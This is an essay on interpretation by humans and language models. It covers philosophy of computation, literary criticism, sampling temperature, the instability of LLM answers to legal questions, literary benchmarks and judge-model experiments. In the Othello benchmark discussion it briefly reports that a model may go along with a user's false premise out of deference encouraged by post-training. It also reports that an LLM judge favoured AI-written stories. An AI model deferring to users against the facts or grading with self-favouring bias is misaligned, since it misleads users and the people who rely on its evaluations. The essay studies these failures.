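David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that running a program takes more than a matching sequence of states. The machine's states must cause one another as the program specifies, and the machine must be set up so that other inputs would also have produced the right results. A typist who presses Q in WordStar gets a Q, but would have got a W if she had pressed W. Labels chosen to fit what a wall happened to do give no reason to expect the right result from a different input. Chalmers found that even this condition was too weak for programs whose states have no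 parts, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it. He therefore required each part of the program's state to correspond to a separate part of the machine. A program with only 100 on–off parts has 2<sup>100</sup> possible states, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the machine must be set up to go from each one to the correct next state.

This seems to rule out the wall. Searle allowed that a stricter definition of this kind might do so, but he thought the deeper problem would remain, because syntax isn't a term in physics. That objection is weak by itself, since "heart" and "traffic jam" aren't terms in physics either, and whether a road is jammed doesn't depend on who is looking.

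From Chalmers's reply we can tell which program a machine is running, but not what the program is about. The chess computer and the war computer have the same causal structure, so they satisfy his conditions equally well. He accepts this, since his account of computation leaves meaning out. Something else, such as a camera pointed at a chessboard or a history of training on chess games, would have to connect the 9 with a queen rather than a tank column.

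A language model leaves less room for a second key than the grid does, because an interpretation has to make sense of an enormous number of connections at once. An interpretation on which "rose" stands for gearboxes must also explain the word's connection to "thorn". But Putnam showed in 1981 that one can systematically reassign what all the words of a language refer to without changing which sentences are true. His argument applies to English as people speak it, so structure alone doesn't determine what people's words refer to either. Either people have something besides structure that does, in which case the question is whether a machine could have it too, or their words are open to the same charge of arbitrariness.

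### From a count to a reading

Critics were counting things in literature long before language models. *Technologies of Literature* cites Caroline Spurgeon, who was classifying 7,000 images in Shakespeare's plays in 1927. By the 1960s, scholars in stylistics were using computers and linguistics to describe how authors write.

Stanley Fish attacked stylistics in a 1973 essay, *What Is Stylistics and Why Are They Saying Such Terrible Things About It?* One of his targets was Louis Milic, who had used a computer to study Jonathan Swift's prose. Milic found that Swift wrote many lists, and took this as a sign of a fertile and well-stocked mind. Fish objected that the count didn't lead to this conclusion, because the same lists could just as well suggest a man who couldn't decide what to leave out. According to Fish, a critic who finds a pattern and then gives it a meaning is being arbitrary, while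 one who picks out a pattern because it fits a reading they already hold is arguing in a circle.

Nan Z. Da made a related case against more recent work in *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies* (2019). She re-examined several published studies and concluded that their findings were either obvious or poorly supported. In one of them, Andrew Piper had found that the vocabulary of Augustine's *Confessions* changes after the conversion it describes, and connected the change with conversion itself. But the last three books turn from Augustine's life to Genesis, so the change of subject could explain much of the difference. Da's criticism is partly statistical, since she doubted that many of the patterns existed, whereas Fish would have objected even to a perfect count.

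Stephen Ramsay accepts in *Reading Machines* (2011) that a count doesn't prove a reading, but he doesn't think critics ever set out to prove readings. He used a computer to find the words that distinguish each of the six speakers in Virginia Woolf's *The Waves*. A common version of the method multiplies the number of times a speaker uses a word by log(6/*n*), where *n* is the number of speakers who use it. A word that all six use scores zero, because log 1 is zero, and a word that one speaker uses often and the others never use scores highly. The list for Louis included "Australian", "western" and "Nile". A critic can't tell from these words what Louis is like, but Ramsay thinks the list is worth making if it prompts the critic to go back to the novel and ask why a banker's son from Brisbane keeps thinking about Egypt.

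Underwood's defence is stricter. In *Distant Horizons* (2019) he trains a statistical model on books that past readers put in a category, such as detective fiction, and then tests whether it can recognise unseen books in that category. A pattern that the researcher had only imagined would fail the test. This is a good answer to the worry that the patterns aren't there, but a weaker answer to Fish, because critics can still disagree about what it means that a model reliably recognises detective stories.

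Human critics take the same unregulated step when they notice something by eye. Attridge hears perfection in Blake's "rose", but he follows no rule to get from the word to the idea. Fish later supplied the best evidence that this problem is general. In 1971 he left the names of linguists and critics (Jacobs, Rosenbaum, Levin, Thorne, Hayes and Ohman) on a blackboard and told his next class, which was studying religious verse, that they were a poem. The students found Jacob's ladder, a rose tree that stood for the Virgin Mary, and the crown of thorns. One counted letters and reported that S, O and N were the most prominent.

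That count is wrong. A and E appear four times each, as often as O and N, while S appears three times. Anybody can check this, but it is hard to say what evidence, other than the origin of the list, would show that "Thorne" doesn't refer to the crown of thorns. Counting can therefore make one step of an interpretation easier to check, even if it doesn't help with the next.

The step to a reading is also less free than Fish suggested if critics test the reading afterwards. Perrine didn't care how anyone arrived at a reading of *The Sick Rose*, only whether the details of the poem contradicted it. A count is at a disadvantage here because it leaves out most of the details that could contradict the reading. A critic can't learn what is in Swift's lists from how many there are. A language model has the whole sentence, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But a reader can't see which patterns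 produced the model's interpretation and has to judge the result.

Counting also begins with decisions that are easy to forget. Spurgeon had to decide what was an image before she could count any. *Interpretation; or, AI's Missing Algorithm* discusses the media theorist Florian Cramer's argument that data analysis always involves interpretation, starting with the choice of what to record, although analysts tend to treat interpretation as a defect to remove.

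### Picking, choosing and committing

Even careful testing can leave two readings equally well supported. In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from picking. People choose when they have a reason to prefer one option. They pick when they have no such reason and don't care which option they get, but would rather have one than none. A shopper picks from a shelf of identical soup tins. This isn't irrational, since waiting for a reason to prefer one tin would mean getting no soup. A teacher who needs some reading of Blake's worm to start a discussion, and who thinks jealousy and experience are equally well supported, can pick in the same way.

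The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that many hard choices are different. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in law and one in music. A slightly higher salary in law usually wouldn't settle the matter. If the two careers were exactly equal, it would, just as a penny off would settle which tin to buy. Chang concludes that neither career is better and that they aren't equal either, and calls them "on a par". In such cases, she says, a person can commit to one option rather than just pick it, and the commitment gives them a new reason to favour it.

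Choosing between readings of a poem can be like choosing between careers. A critic torn between reading a Blake poem as about jealousy and reading it as about experience might find another detail that slightly favours jealousy and still be torn. If she then commits to the jealousy reading, she will read Blake's other poems with it in mind and defend it against colleagues, and she will have a position to give up if they change her mind.

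But Chang's view fits careers better than it fits poems. Committing to music can make it the better life for that person, but a critic can't make Blake's worm stand for jealousy by committing to that reading, at least if the poem already meant something. Her commitment gives her a reason to work on the reading and see how much of the poem it explains, which is different from a reason to believe it. Someone who agrees with Gadamer that understanding a text includes applying it to the present may find the difference smaller.

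### What temperature does

A language model also has to settle on something when several continuations have support. Suppose it must complete "The worm stands for" with either "jealousy" or "experience", and gives them scores of 2.0 and 1.5. A setting called temperature determines how much the gap between the scores matters. The program divides each score by the temperature *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

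*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

| Temperature | "jealousy" | "experience" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 44% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% |
| near 0 | always | never |

The program then draws a word at random with these probabilities. The example is simplified, since a model scores tokens, not readings, and an essay on Blake takes hundreds of draws. If an early draw produces "jealousy", later words depend on it, and the rest of the essay will probably argue for jealousy. Another user who sends the same request may get an equally confident essay about experience.

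If the two scores were the same, the draw would be a case of picking, no worse than taking a tin from the shelf. It is harder to defend with scores of 2.0 and 1.5. The higher score is something like a reason to prefer jealousy, yet at a temperature of 1 the model gives the other answer more than a third of the time. Drawing answers this way might help a teacher who wants to show a class several readings, but it would be a bad way to decide whether a man may ride his scooter in the park.

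Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but it doesn't produce commitment in Chang's sense, because it adds no new reason for either answer. The model then picks the higher-scoring answer whether it leads by 0.001 or by 5, and the user can't see the size of the lead.

Defenders of language models can reply that the random draw is the least important part because the scores reflect reasons, and there is good evidence that they often do. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a term in real contracts and asked models to predict it from the rest. When they rewrote other parts of a contract to support the opposite term, the predictions shifted in that direction. When the reasons are strong enough, randomness hardly matters. If one answer scores 10 points higher than the other, the lower-scoring answer comes up about once in 22,000 draws at a temperature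 of 1. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 eight versions of a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. Although OpenAI fixes that model's temperature at 1, GPT-5 gave the answer they counted as legally correct in all 200 runs.

But scores can also reflect things that aren't reasons, and lowering the temperature doesn't remove their influence. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested how models apply written rules to Korean customer-support conversations. When a rule's literal wording and purpose might diverge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed the literal reading 78% of the time if the rule was in Korean and 65% if it was in English.

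### The same legal question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tested whether models give the same answer each time they are asked about a hard case. They used 500 decisions of the US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. A model summarised each case in five paragraphs, changing the names and including the best arguments for both sides. The researchers then asked three leading models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times in identical words at a temperature of zero.

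Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, which had a fixed temperature of 1, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it was given. A question counted as unstable if even one of 20 answers differed from the rest, so Gemini's figure doesn't mean that half of its answers were random.

The answers varied even at a temperature of zero. One suggested cause is rounding, though the companies don't publish enough detail for outsiders to be sure. Computers round their results as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a busy data centre may not always use the same order. If two words have almost the same score, this can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then depends on that word.

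A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In a case on commercial speech, for instance, a restriction had to be no more extensive than necessary, and the models sometimes found that it met this test and sometimes that it didn't. Even so, most of the instability came from the particular model and not from cases with equally supported readings. If the models had wavered only where the law was evenly balanced, they should have wavered on the same questions, but all three did so on just 24 of the 500, compared with the 11 or 12 that chance would predict.

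Deciding a case differs from picking a tin of soup off a shelf, even when the case is evenly balanced. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him. A shopper doesn't care which tin she gets, but both parents cared a great deal about the decision, and they were entitled to one that somebody had made for a reason.

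### Whether newer models still change their answers

Newer models still change their answers, though the best seem to do so less often. The closest repeat of the experiment, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), used 15 cases that had split appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, including five from the earlier dataset. When the models saw only the facts and the legal issue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer in 97% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 92%. These percentages count trials, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme counted questions, so we can't tell exactly how much has improved.

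Suttle and Lillis also gave the models an argument for each side, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, which should have no legal bearing on who wins. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model, and in 11% to 18% for those three.

Tests outside the law give similar results. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, asked nine models to rule on borderline material, such as whether a message was toxic. Between 2% and 9% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, added random characters or swapped the order of two arguments. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), two of the newest models graded scientific research by AI agents four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade each time to 86.5% of submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 57.7%. Claude was slightly more consistent on the individual criteria, but its changes more often fell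 on the criteria that decided whether a submission passed.

These results weaken the claim that a model's answer expresses a settled view of the case. They don't show that a person would do better, since people, including judges, are inconsistent too. But a person who decides two identical cases differently can look back at the earlier decision and explain the change, while a new run of a model normally has no access to the previous one.

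Greater consistency would not remove every kind of arbitrariness. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that a model will settle on one reading where several are defensible. For example, a judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of a word assumes that there is one correct answer. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people to put numbers on what is legally reasonable, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take. They asked each model 20 times at a temperature of 1, yet the models' answers varied less than people's. The comparison is a little unfair, because 20 answers from one model are more like 20 answers from one person than answers from 20 different people. But the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

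A Thai study found the same tendency across models from different companies. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same answers to a mock bar exam. The official marking rules didn't say what to do when a candidate reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Both policies are coherent, and the rules favour neither. Of the 26 models, 22 marked at or near the generous level, and none consistently matched the strict examiner.

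A user who suspects a case is close can run a model 20 times and see how its answers split. That would expose the kind of inconsistency Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found. But it probably wouldn't have revealed the strict examiner's reading, which a candidate would have met by being assigned to a different examiner.

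## How well current models interpret literature

Literary critics have no official marking rules, not even incomplete ones like those of the Thai bar exam. Researchers scoring a model's reading of a poem therefore have to decide for themselves what makes a reading good. Most have compared the model's answer with one chosen in advance. This makes answers easy to mark but works badly when good critics can read the same poem differently.

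### Tests from 2025

Experienced readers seemed to be ahead of the models in May 2025. *KRISTEVA* (Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) tested close reading with 1,331 multiple-choice questions based on 49 student essays from an introductory university course. The models had to identify a stylistic feature such as a metaphor, explain what it does in the passage, recall relevant history, and connect the feature to that history. The best of the 19 models, Microsoft's fairly small Phi-4, got 69.7% right. Random guessing would have got about 25%.

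Three PhD students in the humanities answered some of the same questions as the models. Sui and colleagues report that people beat the models on 10 of the 11 kinds of task, but this favours the students because it compares the best of the three on each task with the best model. The students' average beats the best model on three tasks, ties on one and loses on seven, though this favours the models because the best is chosen from 19. Over all the tasks, the students averaged 65.6%, slightly below Phi-4, although one of them scored 74.7%.

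The format may also have helped the models. The right answers came from student essays that had scored at least 80%, and another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, wrote most of the wrong ones. Two of the PhD students said they found it hard to adapt to the questions. Close readers normally have to come up with a reading, but here they only had to recognise one.

Finding evidence for a claim is closer to what critics do. Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, removed a quotation from a piece of published criticism, gave a model the whole novel and asked it to find the missing passage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right passage in 62.5% of 40 examples. One of the researchers, who has a degree in English literature and had read the novels, found it in 55%. She took about 12 minutes per example, and the model took 45 seconds.

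One critic had called Roger Chillingworth, the villain of *The Scarlet Letter*, a figure of melodrama. Three leading models wrongly chose a description of his uneven shoulders as the critic's supporting quotation. The human expert considered that passage too, but correctly chose one in which horror twists across his face like a snake, because it was more melodramatic. In an example from *Frankenstein*, she and Gemini both chose the crowd's reaction to Elizabeth's speech at Justine's trial and gave sensible reasons, but their answers counted as wrong because the critic had quoted something else.

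Another 2025 study, Dörpinghaus and Tiemann's *Do LLMs dream of antique hermeneutics?*, reached a much harsher conclusion on weaker evidence. It tested whether models could apply hermeneutic methods from philosophy, theology, sociology and literary studies. Dörpinghaus and Tiemann gave four models a poem by Friedrich Schiller, a passage from the Acts of the Apostles, part of an essay by Kant, and the German for "Good evening, ladies and gentlemen". Each model had to divide each text into sections and count the actors in it, and repeated the task ten times. The results varied widely. Qwen 2.5 divided Schiller's poem into anywhere from 7 to 83 sections, and GPT-4 found between 0 and 28 actors in it. GPT-4 also split the German version of the Bible passage into 21 or 22 sections, but the English version into 7 to 10.

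Dörpinghaus and Tiemann conclude that the models were not applying any coherent hermeneutic method. Qwen's counts ranged from 7 to 83, which makes it hard to believe that it analysed the poem's organisation consistently. But the researchers measured only the number of sections and actors, and did not assess any interpretation of the poem. Two critics could agree about what Schiller's poem means and still disagree about whether the "millions" it embraces are one actor or many. All four models are also now old.

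### Two hundred and thirty-six questions from experts

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed recent test. Seven linguists, two philosophers and two literary scholars wrote 236 questions that need a written answer, along with an ideal answer to each. Six of these experts then marked the answers of 17 models, giving 0 for little or no successful analysis, 1 for a substantial answer that was incomplete or partly wrong, and 2 for a satisfactory one. They considered how fully each answer covered the ideal one and whether it was accurate and relevant. A model that got 1 on every question would score 50%.

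OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also marked the models' answers to reworded versions of 222 of the questions. The table gives both sets of scores for those 222.

| Model | Marked by experts | Marked by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.3% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64.4% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.9% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 Base | 2.7% | 7.9% |

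The last model is a base model, meaning it has had no post-training. The only other base model in the test, from Mistral, scored 2.5%. A base model tends to continue a question instead of answering it, and Foster and colleagues also gave these two less room to write, so the scores don't show that base models learn almost nothing about literature from text. They conclude, more cautiously, that post-training makes a model's knowledge of language usable.

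On the 40 questions that involved literary analysis, the average score was 35.1%, compared with 45.3% for logic. This average covers all 17 models, including the two base models and several small ones, so it does not show how well the best systems perform. Foster and colleagues also marked the separate skills that each question tested. On questions about texts, most of them literary or historical, the three commercial models earned full credit for 52.5% of these skills, while the post-trained open models earned it for 27.4%. The commercial models did better in logic, where they earned full credit for 73.3%. All three companies now have newer models (Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra), which LALA did not test.

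### Othello's love and Hamlet the chatbot

In one LALA question, the model has to explain how a speech shows Othello's jealous suspicions about his wife, Desdemona. He calls her "Excellent wretch!" and says that when he stops loving her, "Chaos is come again". But Othello does not suspect her at this point in the play. The ideal answer includes this fact, along with Samuel Johnson's point that "wretch" was a term of great tenderness in Shakespeare's English. On average, the models earned only 29% of the marks.

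A model that accepts the question's premise has misdescribed the play, but we can't tell why from the score. The model may lack knowledge of the plot, or it may have that knowledge but agree with the user anyway, which post-training can encourage. Researchers could find out which by also asking a neutral question, such as what Othello feels in this speech. A model that answered only the neutral question correctly would be able to read the speech but too ready to defer to its user.

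The ideal answer's claim that Othello's endearment is "total and unambiguous" is open to dispute. Earlier in the scene, Iago has suggested that Cassio slipped away from Desdemona looking guilty, and soon after this speech he begins trying in earnest to make Othello jealous. A critic might say that Othello doesn't yet suspect Desdemona but that his talk of perdition and chaos sounds ominous. That critic would have spotted the false premise but could still lose a mark for finding the speech ambiguous.

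The experts gave every model zero on a question that asked how rewriting Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of a chatbot's reply changes its meaning and turns it into a parody. GPT-5.6 Sol graded 170 answers to reworded versions of this question and gave 168 of them zero. This is better evidence than the experts' zeros alone, because the experts also gave every model zero on ten other questions, and Sol awarded 47% of the marks on one of those.

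The Hamlet result therefore looks like a real weakness. Close reading starts with noticing odd wording, as when a reader of Blake stops at a worm that flies. Foster and colleagues found the same kind of mistake on other questions, where models gave a familiar interpretation without checking it against the words they were given. One failure, by GPT-5.6 Sol, is easier to forgive. When it answered the question itself, it took the passage as a possible sign that the user was suicidal and offered crisis advice. It missed the parody, but an essay on parody would have been a worse answer if the user had been in distress.

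### The trouble with one ideal answer

Nobody gave the LALA questions to people who had not helped to write them. Foster and colleagues say the benchmark measures how closely models match expert linguists and literary analysts, but they did not measure how closely experts match one another. We therefore can't say whether a literature lecturer would score above or below 72.3%. The lack of a human comparison also weakens their main theoretical claim, which is that post-training adds separate skills without producing a general ability to interpret language. Their evidence is that the models' scores are uneven. But a Shakespeare scholar might do badly on the logic questions, and a logician might accept the false premise about Othello, and we wouldn't conclude that either of them lacked that general ability.

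An ideal answer is a reasonable standard when a question contains a factual mistake or an altered text, but an odd one when several readings are defensible. For such questions, the assessors checked whether an answer covered the points that the question's author considered necessary. If Attridge had set a question on *The Sick Rose* and thought a good answer had to mention the perfection that the word "rose" suggests, Staten would have lost marks, even though he had reasons for leaving it out. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that about 50 of their ideal answers are each just one of the possible correct answers, and that assessors had to use more judgement on these.

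Some of the ideal answers do require more than one reading. In one question, a speaker promises "a ton of backstory" and the other replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and full marks required both. DeepSeek R1 said that the listener didn't want to hear it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview mentioned both meanings but decided that the listener wanted to hear it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes a model that settles on one meaning as bypassing the deliberation people would otherwise go through. That seems fair to DeepSeek's answer but less fair to Gemini's, because critics often mention a rival reading and then reject it. Gemini's mistake, if it made one, was to be too confident on the basis of two lines of dialogue.

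The marking had other weaknesses. Each answer got only one human score, so there is no way to check whether a second expert would have agreed. The assessors could also see which model wrote each answer, and someone who expects Claude Fable 5 to do well may read its answers more generously.

### Poets mark readings of their own poems

A model's good reading of *Othello* may draw heavily on the criticism in its training data. *Poller* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 40 unpublished poems from five professional Chinese poets. GPT-4 interpreted each poem under eight headings, including imagery, rhythm, and thought and emotion. The poets then scored GPT-4's readings of their own poems from 0 (completely wrong) to 100 (completely correct).

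The poets gave GPT-4 an average score of 79. No critic had written about these poems, so GPT-4 could not have been repeating what others had said. Its score for thought and emotion was 78.8, almost exactly its average, and its lowest was 76.2, for rhythm. If Dilthey was right that understanding requires feeling, we might instead expect a model without feelings to do worst on what a poem expresses.

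A score of 79 is hard to interpret without human readers to compare it with, since the poets might have given a well-read friend 95 or 60. How much weight the poets' scores deserve also depends on what a poem's meaning is. Knapp and Michaels would regard the poet as the best possible judge, while Gadamer thought a text usually means more than its author had in mind. Still, GPT-4 got most of the meaning right by the standard intentionalists prefer, and it was already an old model by 2026.

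### When models do the marking

Experts are expensive, so researchers increasingly use models to mark other models' answers. This worked surprisingly well in LALA, where the experts and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed about which of two models was better in 132 of 136 pairings. But they used the same ideal answers, so their agreement shows that they applied the same standard in much the same way. If an ideal answer is wrong, both will mark down a good reading.

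The experts and Sol agreed much less about individual questions. On one question involving literary analysis, the experts gave the 17 models 88% of the marks and Sol gave them 2%. The rewording may explain some of the difference, since Sol was marking a different set of answers. Large discrepancies like this can cancel out over 222 questions, leaving the ranking intact. A model judge may therefore be good enough to compare systems but not to tell a student whether one essay about *Othello* is sound.

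A judge can also have the ideal answer and still grade a response wrongly. In one question, Rob is wearing a bright blue shirt and gives Jane a gardener's telephone number from memory. She asks where he got "this number", and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop. They laugh because "number" can also mean a striking piece of clothing. One model explained that Rob had bought a vinyl record and given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. Qwen3 14B, a small model that also served as a judge, gave this invented explanation full marks, while Sol gave it zero.

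Model judges have done worse without an ideal answer to compare against. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi collected 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 written by five recent models. They asked 115 people to rate stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without saying who had written them. The raters gave the human stories an average of 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated the AI stories clearly higher only for authenticity and richness of detail. A model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story a 5 for creativity.

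Llama wrote none of the stories, but it may have favoured writing that resembled its own. Its ratings of the human stories also had little correlation with people's ratings, and almost none for surprise. Each story had only about two human ratings, and two readers can easily disagree about whether an ending is surprising. Some of the mismatch may therefore be noise, but noise would not explain why Llama consistently rated the AI stories higher.

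The contrast with LALA can't be put down to the ideal answers alone, because Llama 3.3 is older and weaker than Sol, and rating a story is a different task from marking an analysis. The Chinese poetry study is a closer test, because the poets and the model judges scored the same readings. Without an answer key, four models gave GPT-4's readings average scores between 88 and 93, while the poets' average was 79. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4 to judge as the poet would, and described the poet's background and views, its average error fell by 57%. So GPT-4 judged more accurately when the prompt gave some indication of the answer the poet was looking for.

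### Benchmarks for questions that scholars still dispute

In *From annotation to reasoning* (September 2026), Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen proposed a way to test models without deciding the right reading beforehand. They start from the fact that scholars can reject an interpretation and still think it well supported. Their example comes from Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", in which the elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city of the Book of Revelation, but then describes ordinary streets. One reader may take this as a hint that she is close to death, while another may find it gently funny that she would inspect heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen.

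Expert readers would check a model's answer for plain errors, such as an invented quotation. They would then assess how well the evidence supports the reading and how the answer deals with alternatives. Finally, they would separately rate how plausible they found the reading. A scholar who prefers the comic interpretation could score the reading about death high for support but lower for plausibility. The researchers would keep each scholar's judgements and reasons instead of reducing them to a majority view.

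This would fix the problem with the *Frankenstein* passage, where a good alternative counted as an error. It depends on scholars agreeing on how well an interpretation is supported even when they disagree about conclusions, which Hershcovich and colleagues say still needs testing. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence. In its experiment on readers helped by AI, two graders separately scored interpretations of poems, and their scores had a correlation of 0.76. But the graders had trained together on a fixed rubric, and the interpretations were only a few sentences long.

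Knowing how far people agree also helps researchers to interpret a model's mistakes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people who sorted texts into categories. In studies where people were fairly consistent, the models' agreement with a person averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. A benchmark with a single right answer would count much of that drop as model error. *LitArc-Bench* (2026), which tracks readers' emotional responses at seven points in a text, instead reports how closely the readers match one another, so that a model's score can be compared with the level of human agreement.

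Hershcovich and colleagues also want to test whether a model revises its reading when a scholar gives a good reason, but keeps it when the scholar merely insists. Testing models on little-known works would make it harder for them to repeat existing criticism. Showing a model a single passage and then the whole story would reveal whether it detects when a later scene undermines its first reading.

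### What would count against the human-only view

Some people who say that only humans can interpret mean that machines will never produce readings as good as a skilled critic's. Researchers could test this by giving models and experienced critics the same new stories. Scholars would then judge how well the evidence supported each reading, without knowing who wrote it. If the models did as well as the critics, and defended and revised their readings as sensibly, this version of the human-only view would be false. The result would need to hold for several languages and kinds of writing, since a model might do well on realist short stories in English and badly on Danish ones.

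Nobody has done this yet. Existing results already count against the more extreme claim that machines can't produce any defensible reading, because poets approved of most of what GPT-4 said about poems it had never seen. If models matched critics on Shakespeare but fell well behind them on new work, that would suggest the models mostly repeat what critics have written. Repeated failures like the one on Hamlet would also support the human-only view, but less strongly, because the next model might succeed.

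Others argue that interpreting requires intentions, a life or a stake in the outcome. This view makes no prediction about how good a model's readings will be, so no benchmark result can count against it, and a model's bad answer about *Othello* isn't evidence for it.

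## AI systems in legal interpretation and judging

A judge who can't choose between two readings of a statute still has to decide the case, whereas a critic can publish both readings of *The Sick Rose*. Researchers can therefore count how often a model and a person reach the same legal decision. Most literary benchmarks lacked a human comparison, but dozens of US federal judges have decided invented cases for research, and researchers can give a model the same case materials.

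In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) give several reasons for testing models with experiments rather than real cases. Published opinions leave out most of the evidence, and a model may have learned the outcome in training. Most disputes also end without a published opinion, so the cases that produce one aren't typical. In an experiment, researchers can change one fact, leave the rest alone and see whether the decision changes.

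### Rules, standards and two views of judging

A rule attaches a definite result to definite facts, such as a fine for driving above 30 miles an hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, requires the judge to decide what is reasonable on, say, a foggy night. The difference is one of degree, because even a rule against vehicles in a park is unclear in some cases, but lawyers generally expect standards to give judges more freedom.

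Formalism is the view that judges should decide by applying statutes, precedents (earlier court decisions) and other legal materials, whether or not they like the result. The American legal realists of the early twentieth century replied that, in practice, policy and personal quirks also influence judges. Many realists also think judges are sometimes right to depart from the formal law, for instance to avoid an injustice. An experiment can test how judges decide, but not how they should decide.

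### A war crimes appeal

The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 federal judges an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supported an army that committed atrocities against civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The issue on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Some judges received an earlier ruling that this proof wasn't required, which supported the conviction, while the others received a ruling that it was required, which supported overturning the conviction.

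Spamann and Klöhn also varied the commander's character. In one version he deeply regretted the violence and helped lead a reconciliation commission after the war. In the other he ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn regarded this difference as legally irrelevant, though Posner and Saran note that a judge might take remorse as a clue to what the commander had intended. Later, 91 law students decided the same appeal.

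Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's most advanced model, each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report between groups.

| Precedent supports | Commander | GPT-4o | Students | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 91% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 92% | 100% |
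| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 60% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 61% | 88% |

The judges upheld the conviction more often when the commander was unrepentant (93%) than when he was remorseful (56%). Precedent affected GPT-4o and the students, while sympathy made little difference to either. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a formalist, like the students, and that the judges are realists.

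Both labels need qualifying. GPT-4o upheld 76% of the convictions when precedent favoured overturning them, compared with 60% for the students. The precedent was not binding, but Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o leaned towards upholding convictions because most real appeals fail. The judges' results are even harder to explain, because they upheld the sympathetic commander's conviction more than twice as often when precedent was on his side as when it was against him. Realism does not account for this pattern, which may be partly chance because there were so few judges.

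Nobody in any group mentioned sympathy when explaining a decision. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, while the judges did so in 61% of theirs. Three judges voted to overturn the conviction but gave reasons for upholding it, a mistake GPT-4o never made. However, the judges had only an hour.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide like a legal realist. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned the commander's reconciliation work but dismissed it. When they told it to decide as a legal realist in the version where precedent supported convicting the sympathetic commander, it upheld the conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the precedent. They suggest that GPT-4o learned an official story about judging from its training text. This is plausible, because judges write opinions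 as if only the law determined their decisions, and a model trained on those opinions would have few examples of any other account.

They also tested other models, and in 12 of 14 further runs the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro was even more formalist. Its rates of upholding the conviction differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, and from the students' by 33.

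Posner and Saran reject the idea that a model that sticks to the law is a better judge than a person who doesn't. They argue that GPT-4o decided like the students, and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals. But students could be better at one part of the job, such as applying an unfamiliar precedent under time pressure, and worse at the rest. The comparison shows that GPT-4o lacked something professionals have, but not that having it was an advantage in the commander's case.

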